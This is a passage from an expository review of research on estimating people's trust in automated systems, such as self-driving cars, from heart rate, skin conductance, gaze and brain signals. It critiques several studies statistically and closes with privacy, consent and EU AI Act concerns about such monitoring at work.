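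A common index of variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose a sensor detects five beats, at 0, 0.80, 1.64, 2.42 and 3.24 seconds.

1. The four intervals between beats are 800, 840, 780 and 820 milliseconds.
2. The differences between neighbouring intervals are +40, −60 and +40.
3. Their squares are 1,600, 3,600 and 1,600, which average 2,267.
4. The square root of 2,267 is about 48, so RMSSD is 48 milliseconds.

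The average interval is 810 milliseconds, which gives a heart rate of 74 beats a minute. Someone with intervals of 805, 815, 805 and 815 has the same heart rate but an RMSSD of only 10 milliseconds. RMSSD also depends on the order of the intervals. If the first person's four intervals had come in the order 780, 800, 820, 840, RMSSD would have been 20 milliseconds, because the heart would have been slowing steadily instead of alternately slowing and speeding up.

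RMSSD is sensitive to errors. If the sensor misses the third beat in the example, it records one interval of 1,620 milliseconds instead of two normal ones, and RMSSD jumps from 48 to 810. Real recordings use many more beats, which reduces the effect, but one missed beat in a 30-second recording of the same heart would still raise RMSSD to about 200. Unless the software catches the error, a driver who shifts in her seat and disturbs the sensor may look extremely relaxed.

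Skin conductance, or electrodermal activity, is simpler. Sweat conducts electricity, so the skin's conductance (measured in microsiemens) rises as the sweat glands become more active. Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* that only the sympathetic branch controls these glands. Researchers usually separate the slowly changing level from the brief rises that follow particular events. Kohn and colleagues note that the hands are especially sensitive to stress, but sensors placed there are inconvenient when a task needs both hands.

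Resting heart rate and skin conductance differ a great deal between people, so researchers subtract a resting measurement from each reading or express the reading relative to the person's own average. The adjusted figure shows whether a driver is more aroused than usual, but not whether she trusts her car more than another driver trusts his.

### From trust to a heartbeat

Heart rate and skin conductance measure trust only indirectly. The argument for using them is that trust in a machine lowers the risk a person feels, which lowers their arousal, which then shows in their heartbeat or skin. At each step, other factors can produce the same reading.

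| Step | What else can make her look calm | What else can make her look aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Trust lowers felt risk | An easy road; confidence that she could take over; a hazard she hasn't noticed | A real hazard, even in a car she trusts |
| Lower felt risk lowers arousal | Fatigue; boredom | A heavy workload; excitement; an argument with a passenger |
| Lower arousal shows in the signal | Sitting still for a long time; a loose electrode | Turning the wheel; a hot car |

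If a machine's failure would do no harm, a person who distrusts it has no reason to be tense. Kohn and colleagues therefore think heart rate and skin conductance would work best as signs of trust in stressful tasks, where having a trusted partner ought to make a noticeable difference. But stressful tasks also tend to involve more hazards and more work, both of which raise arousal whether or not the person trusts the machine.

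Skin conductance rises with any strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, and with mental effort. Kohn and colleagues mention evidence that it also rises when people are more engaged with a robot. A rise that looks like fear of a robot could therefore mean that the person is enjoying the interaction.

The link between trust and the signal weakens with each step in the chain. Suppose each step depends only on the one before it, and the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.7, which would be strong for psychological measurements. The correlation between trust and the signal would then be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, and differences in trust would account for only about 12% of the variation in the signal.

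### A crash with Iris at the wheel

Heart rate entered trust research largely through *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), a driving-simulator study of whether people trust a self-driving car more when it seems human. In Slate (2014), the researchers describe randomly assigning participants at their Chicago laboratory to one of three groups. The first group drove the car themselves. The second had a car that controlled its own steering, braking and acceleration. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a female voice and the name Iris. The study had 100 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*.

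The researchers put every participant through an unavoidable crash caused by another driver. They expected people who trusted a self-driving car to have a smaller rise in heart rate when it crashed, so they included heart-rate change in a composite measure of trust. ISPR's *Cars Are Social Actors* (2014) reports that heart rate changed less in the Iris group than in either of the other groups. People with Iris also said they felt safer and were more willing to give up control than people who drove themselves, and they blamed the car less for the crash.

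The comparison with people who drove themselves is weak evidence about trust, because they were steering and braking, which takes physical effort, and they may have felt responsible for the crash. The comparison between the two self-driving cars is much better, because neither group was driving and both cars behaved identically. Any difference must have come from the name and the voice, or from chance.

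Even so, the voice could have calmed people without making them trust the car. Company can be soothing in a frightening moment, and a radio presenter might have had some of the same effect. The group difference also doesn't show that heart rate indicates how much a particular person trusts the car. Iris might have raised trust in some drivers and soothed others. The group would then score higher on both measures, even if the drivers with the calmest heart rates were not the ones who trusted her most. To estimate one driver's trust, a designer needs the measures to agree within that person from one moment to the next.

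### Thirty drivers on Dutch roads

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, examined individual moments in real traffic. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla for about an hour on an 83 km route near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with systems that kept a distance from the vehicle ahead and helped with steering. Toyota funded the study and employed one of the researchers. Drivers wore heart sensors on the chest and skin electrodes on the left foot. They squeezed a pressure sensor with the thumb whenever they felt at risk, and every 40 seconds an experimenter in the back seat asked how much they trusted the automation and the situation as a whole.

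The researchers first averaged the signals over whole stretches of road. Skin conductance was slightly higher when people used the automation than when they drove by hand, and a component of heart rate variability that reflects parasympathetic activity was lower. Both results suggest that drivers were slightly more aroused with the automation on, although Stapel and colleagues later describe them as contradictory. Most other bodily measures showed no difference.

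Heart rate also fell by 1.2 beats a minute between the quiet motorway and the busy one, and by another 0.8 on the narrow, winding road that came last. Busier and narrower roads should have made drivers more anxious, so the researchers think the fall came from the time people had spent driving. A monitor that used a slower heart rate as a sign of trust would have shown trust growing, but drivers' ratings of the automation didn't differ significantly between the roads.

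The signals were more informative when Stapel and colleagues averaged many similar events. Skin conductance rose when drivers reported risk, when they braked hard, when a collision was seconds away and when the lane-departure system steered the car back into its lane. In hard braking, the rise came 1.25 seconds before the car slowed most sharply, which suggests that drivers were reacting to the danger and not just to the effort of braking. Heart rate rose only afterwards. According to the study's summary, heart rate also rose when the lane-departure system acted, but the detailed results show a rise only for hard braking. Neither signal changed when another vehicle merged ahead or when the driver and the steering system were in conflict.

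The average skin response over many events can be clear even when the response to most individual events is not. For every kind of event, at least a quarter of events produced no skin response, and fewer than half produced one that stood out from normal variation. When drivers reported risk, the typical response reached 0.29 microsiemens, but about a quarter of readings from uneventful periods were that high.

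Stapel and colleagues then trained a neural network to detect individual risk events from ten seconds of heart, skin and pupil data. It flagged 58.6% of the risk events and correctly left 63.7% of the uneventful periods unflagged. If a car used this network on 1,000 ten-second periods, 50 of them risky, it would flag 29 of the risky periods and 345 of the others. Only about 8% of its alerts would be correct, and it would raise about two false alarms a minute. The network was right only 56.1% of the time even on its training data, so poor generalisation to new cases alone does not explain its errors.

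Poor risk reports may have contributed to this result, because a network can't learn to recognise felt risk from mislabelled examples. Half of the drivers said they sometimes forgot to press the sensor, half said they sometimes pressed it late, and only eight had no difficulty with it. Drivers reported risk in only 6.5% of hard-braking events, though they had probably planned some of these. Stapel and colleagues think it more likely that the signals respond to too many things other than risk.

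The study tested whether bodily signals reveal felt risk, from which trust would still have to be inferred. If the signals can't identify moments of felt risk, they will be even worse at identifying trust this way. Felt risk can also be a poor guide to trust in the automation, because a driver who doubts the automation can still feel quite safe with her hands on the wheel. With the automation on, drivers rated their trust in the situation at 83.7% on average and their trust in the automation at 75.4%. Stapel and colleagues suggest that the drivers' confidence in their own driving explains the difference.

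The researchers also compared drivers' ratings of trust and felt risk after the drive. They report a strong correlation but call it positive in one passage and negative in another, so the direction of the relationship is unclear. Only a negative correlation would support the idea that trust lowers felt risk.

Earlier studies disagree on whether heart rate rises or falls when drivers are stressed or uncomfortable. Stapel and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which stress raised drivers' heart rates, and later simulator experiments in which heart rate fell during uncomfortable encounters with other traffic. Both results are possible because the heart often slows briefly when a person concentrates on a possible threat. A monitor designed to detect only a rise would miss this slowing or misclassify it as calm.

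### When the car is frightening and untrustworthy at once

Two simulator studies from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Beat Trustfully*, Mosaferchi, Califano and colleagues (2025) took 21 people through a 29-minute simulated drive in eight stages, designed to build, destroy and rebuild their trust. Heart rates rose when the self-driving car behaved unsafely. In the fastest and riskiest stages, participants reported the most stress (6 out of 10) and the least trust (4.33 out of 10).

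Mosaferchi and colleagues take the agreement between heart rate and ratings as support for a trust questionnaire they had developed. But dangerous driving is frightening in itself. A passenger's heart would probably beat faster as the car sped towards a lorry even if she were certain it would stop in time. In this experiment, the car became frightening and untrustworthy at the same time, so the results can't show whether heart rate was responding to fear or to distrust.

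To separate alarm from distrust, a researcher needs a situation that alarms people without giving them a reason to distrust the car. Stephenson and colleagues nearly created such a situation in a study of 37 people, nearly all over 60, who rode round a university campus in a small driverless pod at walking pace. An operator walking behind the pod secretly controlled it. On one journey, a man talking on his phone stepped in front of the pod, which stopped suddenly and displayed a message that it had detected a hazard. On another, the pod stopped at a place the passenger had chosen.

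Among the 30 people with usable recordings, skin conductance rose after the sudden stop but not after the planned one. Heart rate did not change significantly. Average trust was 9.16 out of 10 after the journey with the sudden stop and 9.00 after the journey with the planned stop, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The passengers had reacted physically to the hazard, but they had also just seen that the pod could deal with one. A monitor that treated the rise in skin conductance as distrust would have tried to reassure people who already trusted the pod almost completely.

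The passengers gave their ratings at the end of each journey, though, after everything had gone well. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that trust may have dipped during the stop and recovered before anyone asked about it. They also suspect that giving the ratings aloud to a researcher made passengers more generous.

Wang (2025), in *Deconstructing Driver State in Smart Cockpits*, tried to match each bodily signal to a different state of mind. Thirty-seven people took part in a simulator experiment that varied conditions to change their perceived risk, trust and fatigue. Heart rate variability, including RMSSD, was related to perceived risk. Skin conductance was lower when trust was higher, and eye measures such as the share of time with the eyes closed were related to fatigue. Wang concludes that perceived risk, trust and fatigue are independent states, each with its own signal.

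If that is right, heart rate variability measures risk, and only skin conductance indicates trust. That would also undermine the usual reason for expecting skin conductance to indicate trust, which is that trust calms people by making them feel safer. If that were the reason, trust and felt risk should be closely related. If they are independent, trust must affect the sweat glands in some other way.

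The studies also disagree about skin conductance, which was the best indicator of *risk* in the road study. They differ in setting, in how they measured the signals and in how they collected ratings, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A designer would interpret a rise in skin conductance as falling trust based on Wang's results, but as a hazard based on those of Stapel and colleagues, and the car would need to respond differently in each case.

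### Seven soldiers and a faster heart

In a US Army study, the relationship between trust and heart rate was the opposite of what researchers usually expect. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator*, analysed data from seven soldiers who spent two weeks operating a simulated armoured vehicle and two robotic ones. The soldiers had automated aids, such as a system that helped them recognise targets. After each mission, they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the automation and in each other. The researchers calculated RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, in 30-second windows and compared it with a resting period in which each soldier watched a video of slow-moving objects.

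On the questionnaire based on Muir and Moray's work, soldiers who reported more trust in the automated systems had faster heart rates (a correlation of 0.37) and lower heart rate variability (−0.30), both of which suggest more arousal. On the Jian checklist, average heart rate was unrelated to trust (−0.02). Soldiers who trusted their human teammates more had higher heart rate variability, as one would expect. The correlation between heart rate and trust in teammates was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, although Crowell and colleagues say that heart rate fell as trust rose.

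They suggest that trusting a person and trusting a machine may affect the body differently, though they present the analysis as exploratory. Alternatively, soldiers may have come to value the aids most in the hardest missions, when the work raised their heart rates. Trust and arousal would then rise together without either causing the other.

The evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in any explanation. The published correlations and p-values imply about 75 sets of ratings, but all came from seven people, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The study also examined about 300 variables. Even if none were related to trust, about 15 would be expected to correlate significantly with any one questionnaire by chance, at the usual 5% level. In a second analysis that corrected for the number of tests, the only heart measure that remained significant was related to how familiar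 soldiers felt with the system, not to how much they trusted it.

Even a reliable correlation of 0.37 would be of little use for estimating one person's trust. If trust ratings typically differ from their average by 15 points (their standard deviation), knowing a person's heart rate would reduce the typical error in estimating that person's trust only from 15 points to about 14.

### Does the 2021 advice still hold?

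In their 2021 review, Kohn and colleagues recommend against relying on skin conductance or heart rate variability as a primary measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. They found that heart rate variability had had limited success as a measure of trust in automation. The studies in which heart measures had worked either concerned trust between people or, like the Iris experiment, combined heart rate with other measures. Kohn and colleagues doubt that either signal will ever correlate more than moderately with trust.

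The later studies give little reason to change that advice. The road study supports it, and the Army report adds the problem that the sign of the relationship may be reversed. The strongest evidence for relaxing it is Wang's finding on skin conductance, because that experiment was designed to distinguish trust from risk and fatigue. But it involved 37 people in a simulator, and showing that a signal is related to trust across a group is easier than using it to estimate a new driver's trust on a real road.

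A more convincing experiment would vary trust and danger separately. Researchers could tell half the drivers that a car had an excellent record and the other half that it had a poor one, then take everyone along the same route, with hazards on only some stretches. If skin conductance reflects trust, it should differ between the two groups on the same stretch. A difference only between stretches with and without hazards would mean that it reflects danger instead.

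For now, heart rate and skin conductance are more useful for detecting that something has changed than for identifying what. A sudden rise in skin conductance could prompt a car to ask the driver whether she is comfortable, or show researchers which moment of a recording to ask her about afterwards. Some projects combine heart data with data from other sensors to try to narrow down the cause.

### Why a calm driver may still be in danger

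Even if these problems were solved and a wristband could measure trust perfectly, its reading, like a questionnaire score, wouldn't show whether a driver trusted her car too much. That also depends on how good the car is, which her pulse doesn't measure.

Two drivers might both believe that their cars can handle 99% of roadworks, when the first driver's car can but the second's can handle only 80%. As long as neither has noticed a problem, they will have the same heart rate, other things being equal, because they have the same beliefs. If half of all drivers with this level of trust are overtrusting, then half of the calm ones are too, so a calm reading doesn't change the probability of overtrust.

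Overtrust is most dangerous when a person does not suspect that anything is wrong, and the body then has nothing to react to. Nobody recorded the pulse of the Ford driver in San Antonio whose car hit a stationary Honda, but if he thought the car was driving safely, a wristband would probably have shown that he was as calm as if the road ahead had been clear.

A driver's tension is just as ambiguous. She may be worrying needlessly about a car that can handle the road, or she may have seen a hazard that its cameras missed. Reassurance from the car would help in the first case but could lead to a fatal crash in the second.

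To distinguish these cases, the car needs a separate estimate of its reliability, as in the control loop described earlier. It can compare that estimate with a driver's trust only after learning how her readings correspond to her answers on a questionnaire, so any faults in the questionnaire also affect the measurement of trust.

The Iris experiment shows that people can be calmer in one car than in another that is just as reliable. The two self-driving cars drove identically, so they deserved the same trust, but people's hearts reacted less in the one with a name and a voice. If that difference reflected trust, then Iris's passengers trusted their car too much, the other group trusted theirs too little, or both, and heartbeat recordings could not show which.

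## Estimating trust from brain activity, gaze and combined sensors

Heart rate and skin conductance respond to many things besides trust, so researchers have added eye trackers and brain sensors and trained computer models to estimate trust from several signals at once.

### What gaze and brain sensors add

An eye tracker uses cameras to work out where a person is looking. People check a machine mainly by looking at it, so looking at it less is more directly connected with trust than any other sign that sensors can record. A driver who trusts her car to steer has less reason to watch what it is doing, whether or not her pulse also slows.

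*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies with contrasting results. In the first, people watched an automated parking system longer when they trusted it less. In the second, which used a self-driving golf cart, heart measures agreed little with what people said or did.

Other things also affect where people look, such as the directions that the driver in San Antonio was following. The link between gaze and trust also depends on the task. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes as they read health information, and found that longer looks at the label naming its author were associated with *more* trust in the information.

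Electroencephalography (EEG) records tiny voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It can track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but each electrode picks up signals from many parts of the brain, along with interference from blinks and muscles.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head and measures how much comes back. Oxygenated blood absorbs the light differently from deoxygenated blood, so the returning light shows how oxygen levels are changing in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. fNIRS is slower than EEG because blood flow takes several seconds to respond to brain activity, but it shows more accurately where the activity happened.

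These sensors might help researchers distinguish doubt about a machine from, say, the physical effort of steering. But no known brain response is specific to trust, so they have to look for responses that change with trust.

Stites and colleagues looked for signs of trust in the EEG of people watching a simulated algorithm respond to letters on a screen. The algorithm was right 60% of the time in some blocks of trials and 90% in others. Its mistakes produced a larger late brain response in the 90% blocks, where they were rarer. The brain often responds this way to unexpected events, so the response may have reflected surprise.

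Only one of 12 correlations between brain responses and trust ratings was statistically significant. Its published p-value of 0.032 seems to be corrected for only two comparisons, and correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19. Participants watched the algorithm without having to rely on it, and the published statistics imply that there were only 24 of them. The experiment is better evidence that the brain registers unexpected errors than that EEG can measure trust.

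### How to build an estimator

*A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines Using EEG and GSR* (Akash and colleagues, 2018) used a quadratic discriminant classifier to estimate trust from EEG and skin conductance, also called GSR. The classifier learns the typical range of measurements for each state, such as trust and distrust, and assigns a new measurement to the state it fits best.

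In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of sensor, more than any earlier trust study they knew of. Twelve people worked with a simulated autonomous system that searched satellite data for troop movements. They could accept its answers, or open the evidence and then agree or disagree. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking the system took time away from that task.

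Each person worked with four versions of the system, on four different days. Two versions were right 84% of the time and the other two 67%. Within each pair, one version gave explanations in natural language and the other in terse, robotic phrases.

The researchers built their estimator in five steps:

1. Record the signals. Participants wore heart, breathing and skin sensors, eye-tracking glasses, and a cap with both EEG and fNIRS sensors. Their button clicks made a seventh stream of data.
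2. Extract features. The researchers cut the recordings into 45-second stretches and summarised each in several hundred numbers, such as average pupil size or the share of the system's answers that the person had checked. They adjusted the bodily measurements for each person's usual or resting level. With scores from questionnaires about each person's background, there were about 680 features.
3. Attach trust labels. After each stretch, the task paused and participants used a slider to rate their agreement with "I trust this autonomous system". Twelve people gave eight ratings in each of six trials on four days, or 2,304 in all.
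4. Fit a model. The estimate of trust was a weighted sum of features.
5. Test the model. The researchers set aside one trial in six from every session, fitted the model to the others and compared its predictions with the ratings in the trials they had set aside. They did this ten times with different random choices.

With 680 features, a model can easily fit accidents in the data. The researchers therefore chose features with a method called LASSO, which looks for the weights β that minimise

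average squared error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

The second part is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. It sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. A larger λ removes more features. The researchers then refitted the remaining weights without the penalty.

### What a Q² of 0.64 means

On the trials they had set aside, Rindfuss and colleagues report an average Q² (Q-squared) of 0.64. Q² compares a model's errors on new data with the errors from always guessing the average rating:

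Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose four new ratings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model predicts 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Its squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.07. The average rating is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.20. Q² is therefore 1 − 0.07/0.20 = 0.65. Perfect predictions would give 1, always guessing the average would give 0, and doing worse than that would give a negative Q².

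In the satellite task, the model's typical error was 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the Q² of 0.64, this implies that always guessing the average would have produced a typical error of about 0.21. The model did clearly better, but guessing the average is easy to beat when people differ in how much they trust machines in general.

For example, suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.17, and each person's ratings vary around her average with a standard deviation of 0.12. All the ratings together would then have a standard deviation of about 0.21, as in the experiment. A model that always guessed each person's average would have a Q² of 0.67, even though it would miss every change in her trust.

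Rindfuss and colleagues don't report how well this simpler guess would have done. Some of their participants gave consistently high or low ratings, and the final model included 14 features from the background questionnaires. With only 12 participants, 11 such features could be enough to give each person a separate baseline. In their plots, the predictions rise and fall with the ratings, so the model probably tracked some changes too, but the Q² doesn't show how much of its success came from tracking them.

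The model was also less accurate for people whose trust changed sharply, according to the researchers. Tracking matters most for these people. In one of the ten tests, the typical error ranged from 0.07 for one participant to 0.21 for another.

The paper acknowledges that predictions got worse when all of a person's data was removed before fitting the model, but it gives no figure. The Q² of 0.64 therefore applies to people whose ratings were already used to fit the model. Anyone using the model would first have to interrupt each new operator many times to ask about her trust.

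### Which features survived

After the tests, the researchers fitted a final model to all the data:

| Source | Features available | Features kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and details of the session | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Background questionnaires | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| fNIRS | 360 | 157 | 44% |
| Skin conductance | 63 | 26 | 41% |
| Heart | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Breathing | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| EEG | 125 | 35 | 28% |
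| Eyes | 37 | 10 | 27% |

(These add up to 271 features, although the paper gives the model's size as 279.)

The table doesn't rank the sensors by usefulness. LASSO kept nine heart features, but they may have improved the predictions a lot or hardly at all. When two features carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep either, and the ten test models often kept different features but performed about equally well. Gaze has the lowest share even though it has the clearest connection with trust, perhaps because clicks already showed which answers people had checked.

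Some features would be hard to use in practice. The 16 features in the first row included the system's style of explanation and a rating, given after each trial, of how much the person had relied on its recommendations. A system that estimates trust during a task can't use that rating, because the person gives it only at the end.

### Four other estimators

Later estimators have used different tasks and much easier or harder tests. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people take turns with a robot arm to stack blocks, and combined heart, skin and muscle signals with a score for how well the stacking was going. Sun and colleagues used gaze, heart, skin conductance and skin temperature to estimate trust in health information from either professionals or a language model.

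Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, tried to predict whether each user of an app for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) would choose the AI's recommendation or a human's. They filmed users' faces and recorded their skin conductance during use. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, used a version of the satellite task, with EEG as the only sensor.

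| Study | People | What counted as trust | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 | Slider every 45 seconds | New trials, same people and days | Q² of 0.64 |
| Guo and colleagues | 30 | Muir's questionnaire after each block | Not described | 81.1% correct on three levels, 74.3% on seven |
| Sun and colleagues | 40 | Questionnaire after each text | New people | 73% correct on high or low |
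| Shamszare and Choudhury | 60 | Choosing the AI's advice | 12 new decisions | 83% correct |
| Qin and colleagues | 10 | Slider every 30 seconds | New trials, same people and days | Correlation of 0.60 |

The percentages are not comparable, because guessing works better in some tests than in others. Sun and colleagues divided ratings at the middle, so a guess would be right about half the time. Shamszare and Choudhury used 12 decisions as a test, and eight favoured the AI, so always predicting "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. Their comparison program always predicted "human", so it was right only 33% of the time.

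An accuracy of 83% means that their model got ten of the 12 decisions right, two more than always predicting "AI" would have. With so few decisions, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 52% to 98%. Choosing the AI's advice is also an act of reliance and may not reflect trust in the AI, since someone might choose it because she distrusts the human alternative.

The result from Sun and colleagues is more informative because they tested each person with a model trained only on other people. But the 73% accuracy came from the best of ten algorithms, and choosing the best one after seeing the results tends to overstate its accuracy. The eye tracker also recorded people while they filled in the trust questionnaire, and those who gave low ratings moved their eyes around the rating scale more. If the models used these movements, as the description suggests, part of their accuracy came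 from how people behaved while answering the questionnaire that the models were meant to replace.

Qin and colleagues estimated trust by compressing 372 EEG features into two hidden variables that change gradually over time. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model that also allowed for change over time and 0.36 for one that didn't. The first two models had almost the same typical error (0.123 and 0.128), with no statistically significant difference.

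The more complex model also used EEG from later in the trial to estimate trust at each moment, while the simpler model apparently used only data up to that moment. This may explain some of the difference. A system that had to respond during the task would not have the later data, so its estimates could be less accurate.

### Detecting the task or the day instead of trust

A model can also score well by detecting something that was merely correlated with trust in the experiment. Suppose researchers make a machine reliable in half of their trials and faulty in the other half, then label the reliable trials "trust" and the faulty ones "distrust". If people actually trust the machine in 70% of the reliable trials and 30% of the faulty ones, a classifier that always identifies the type of trial will score 100% against the labels but match people's real attitudes only 70% of the time.

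Asking people for ratings avoids the false labels but doesn't remove the problem. In the block-stacking study, participants saw the blocks directly in the easy task, through cameras in the medium one and through upside-down camera images in the hard one. Both trust and mental workload were lowest in the easy task and highest in the hard one. Guo and colleagues' model may therefore owe some of its accuracy to detecting how hard people were working. If people were doing an easy job with a robot they trusted a lot, the same model might wrongly estimate that their trust was low.

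They also don't explain how they divided their data for training and testing. They cut the heart and skin recordings into three-second windows, and gave every window between two questionnaires the same trust label. If they divided the windows at random, a model could have been tested on windows right next to the ones it was trained on, from the same person and with the same label.

The satellite studies had a related weakness. Participants used a different version of the system each day, so anything that differed between days, such as the exact position of the cap or how well the person had slept, also differed between versions. Because the models were trained and tested on trials from the same days, they could have learned to associate the features of one day's recording with high ratings, which would not help on a fifth day. Researchers could check for this by training a model on three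 days and testing it on the fourth.

### When overtrust is rare

Like the alarm for rare faults described earlier, even an estimator that passed these tests could produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a monitor compares a person's estimated trust with the machine's reliability. It detects 80% of the moments when she overtrusts the machine (its sensitivity) and gives no alert in 80% of the other moments (its specificity). If overtrust is present 10% of the time, then in 1,000 moments:

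| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No overtrust | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alerts (31%) are right. The monitor is correct in 80% of all moments, but a monitor that never gave an alert would be correct in 90% of them while missing every case of overtrust. If overtrust were present only 1% of the time, about 4% of alerts would be right.

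If overtrust is present in 100 of 1,000 moments and the monitor detects 80 of them, it can raise only 20 false alerts in the other 900 moments for 80% of its alerts to be right. That requires a specificity of about 98%, far higher than these studies have shown. False alerts may still be tolerable if each one only adds a short reminder to the screen, but not if it takes control away from the operator.

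### What do the sensors add?

A system usually has data on its own performance and its user's clicks, which can be collected without her wearing anything. Sensors are worth the trouble only if they improve on an estimate of trust made from these data.

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing this:

| Information used | Correct on three levels of trust |
|---|---|
| Stacking performance alone | 73.1% |
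| Heart, skin and muscle signals | 78.5% |
| Both | 81.1% |

The bodily signals therefore added eight percentage points to what performance alone predicted. But the performance score covered only how well people and the robot had placed the blocks. The system also had a record of which camera view it was showing, and the view was related to trust. If the sensor readings mainly reflected how hard the task was, giving the model the difficulty level could have produced the same benefit. Small differences in the results also need caution, because heart and skin signals together did slightly worse (75.3%) than either alone (about 77%).

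In the health-information study, the benefit of adding heart and skin sensors to gaze tracking depended on the method. The best models for telling high trust from low were right 73% of the time with gaze alone and 72% with the other sensors added. When Sun and colleagues tried to predict the exact trust score, adding the sensors raised the share of variation explained by their best model from 25% to 35%, but the share stayed at 20% in a simple linear model. No heart or skin measure was significantly correlated with trust by itself.

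Shamszare and Choudhury say that combining face and skin conductance data significantly improved their predictions. However, in the same period before the decision, the selected face model was right 83% of the time with or without skin conductance data.

It is still unclear whether brain sensors improve estimates of trust beyond what clicks alone can provide. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded the data needed to answer this but report results only for all the data streams combined. They plan to find out how many sensors they could remove. A useful comparison would start with a model that used only the system's recent performance, the person's clicks and their average rating so far, then add gaze, and finally add the other sensors. It would have to test the models on days, and preferably people, left out of the training data.

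Gaze is the measure most likely to be useful outside the laboratory. The Ford in San Antonio already tracked where its driver was looking, and gaze can be recorded even when a passive supervisor, who may watch a screen for minutes, isn't clicking anything. The full set of sensors in the satellite study took two trained people to fit, and Rindfuss and colleagues accept that wearing them all at work would be unrealistic.

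### Consent and monitoring at work

Data recorded to estimate trust can reveal much else about a person. Heart data may show an irregular heartbeat, and gaze data may show what she reads and what holds her attention. Sun and colleagues raise concerns about consent and privacy, and recommend keeping the data secure on the user's own device and asking for consent continuously. They also mention that cameras can track gaze through a web page and measure the pulse from video of a face. People might not know that a webcam was measuring their pulse, whereas they would notice an EEG cap.

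Consent is weaker at work, where an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. Rindfuss and colleagues suggest that operators could wear sensors throughout the working day to give a live estimate of their trust. The estimates are meant to help people and machines work together, but a manager could also use them to identify staff who doubt a new system. Those doubts may be justified, and employees may become less willing to voice them if they know they are being monitored for doubt. If the estimates were as unreliable as in the example above, a manager who acted on every alert would be wrong about seven times in ten.

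Estimators can also treat people unfairly. The final model in the satellite study used age and race as predictors. In a group of 12 people, these may have done little more than help the model identify individuals. In a workplace, a model like this could give different trust estimates for two operators of different races even if their behaviour and sensor readings were identical.

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition more broadly, as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, but its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Where emotion recognition is allowed, people exposed to it must generally be told.

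The Act's definition doesn't mention trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude, so a company could argue that its estimator infers neither an emotion nor an intention. That argument would be weak for a system like Shamszare and Choudhury's, because it first classifies faces by emotions such as happiness, fear and anger. It would be stronger for a system that measured only how often an operator looked at a control panel.

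The safety exception might cover a monitor that warned a train driver when she stopped checking the automation. It would be much harder to apply to an office tool that measured whether staff had come to like a new chatbot. A company might avoid the emotion rules altogether, and still be able to use trust estimates against its employees, by basing the estimates on which recommendations they accept. A record of those choices is not obviously biometric data.
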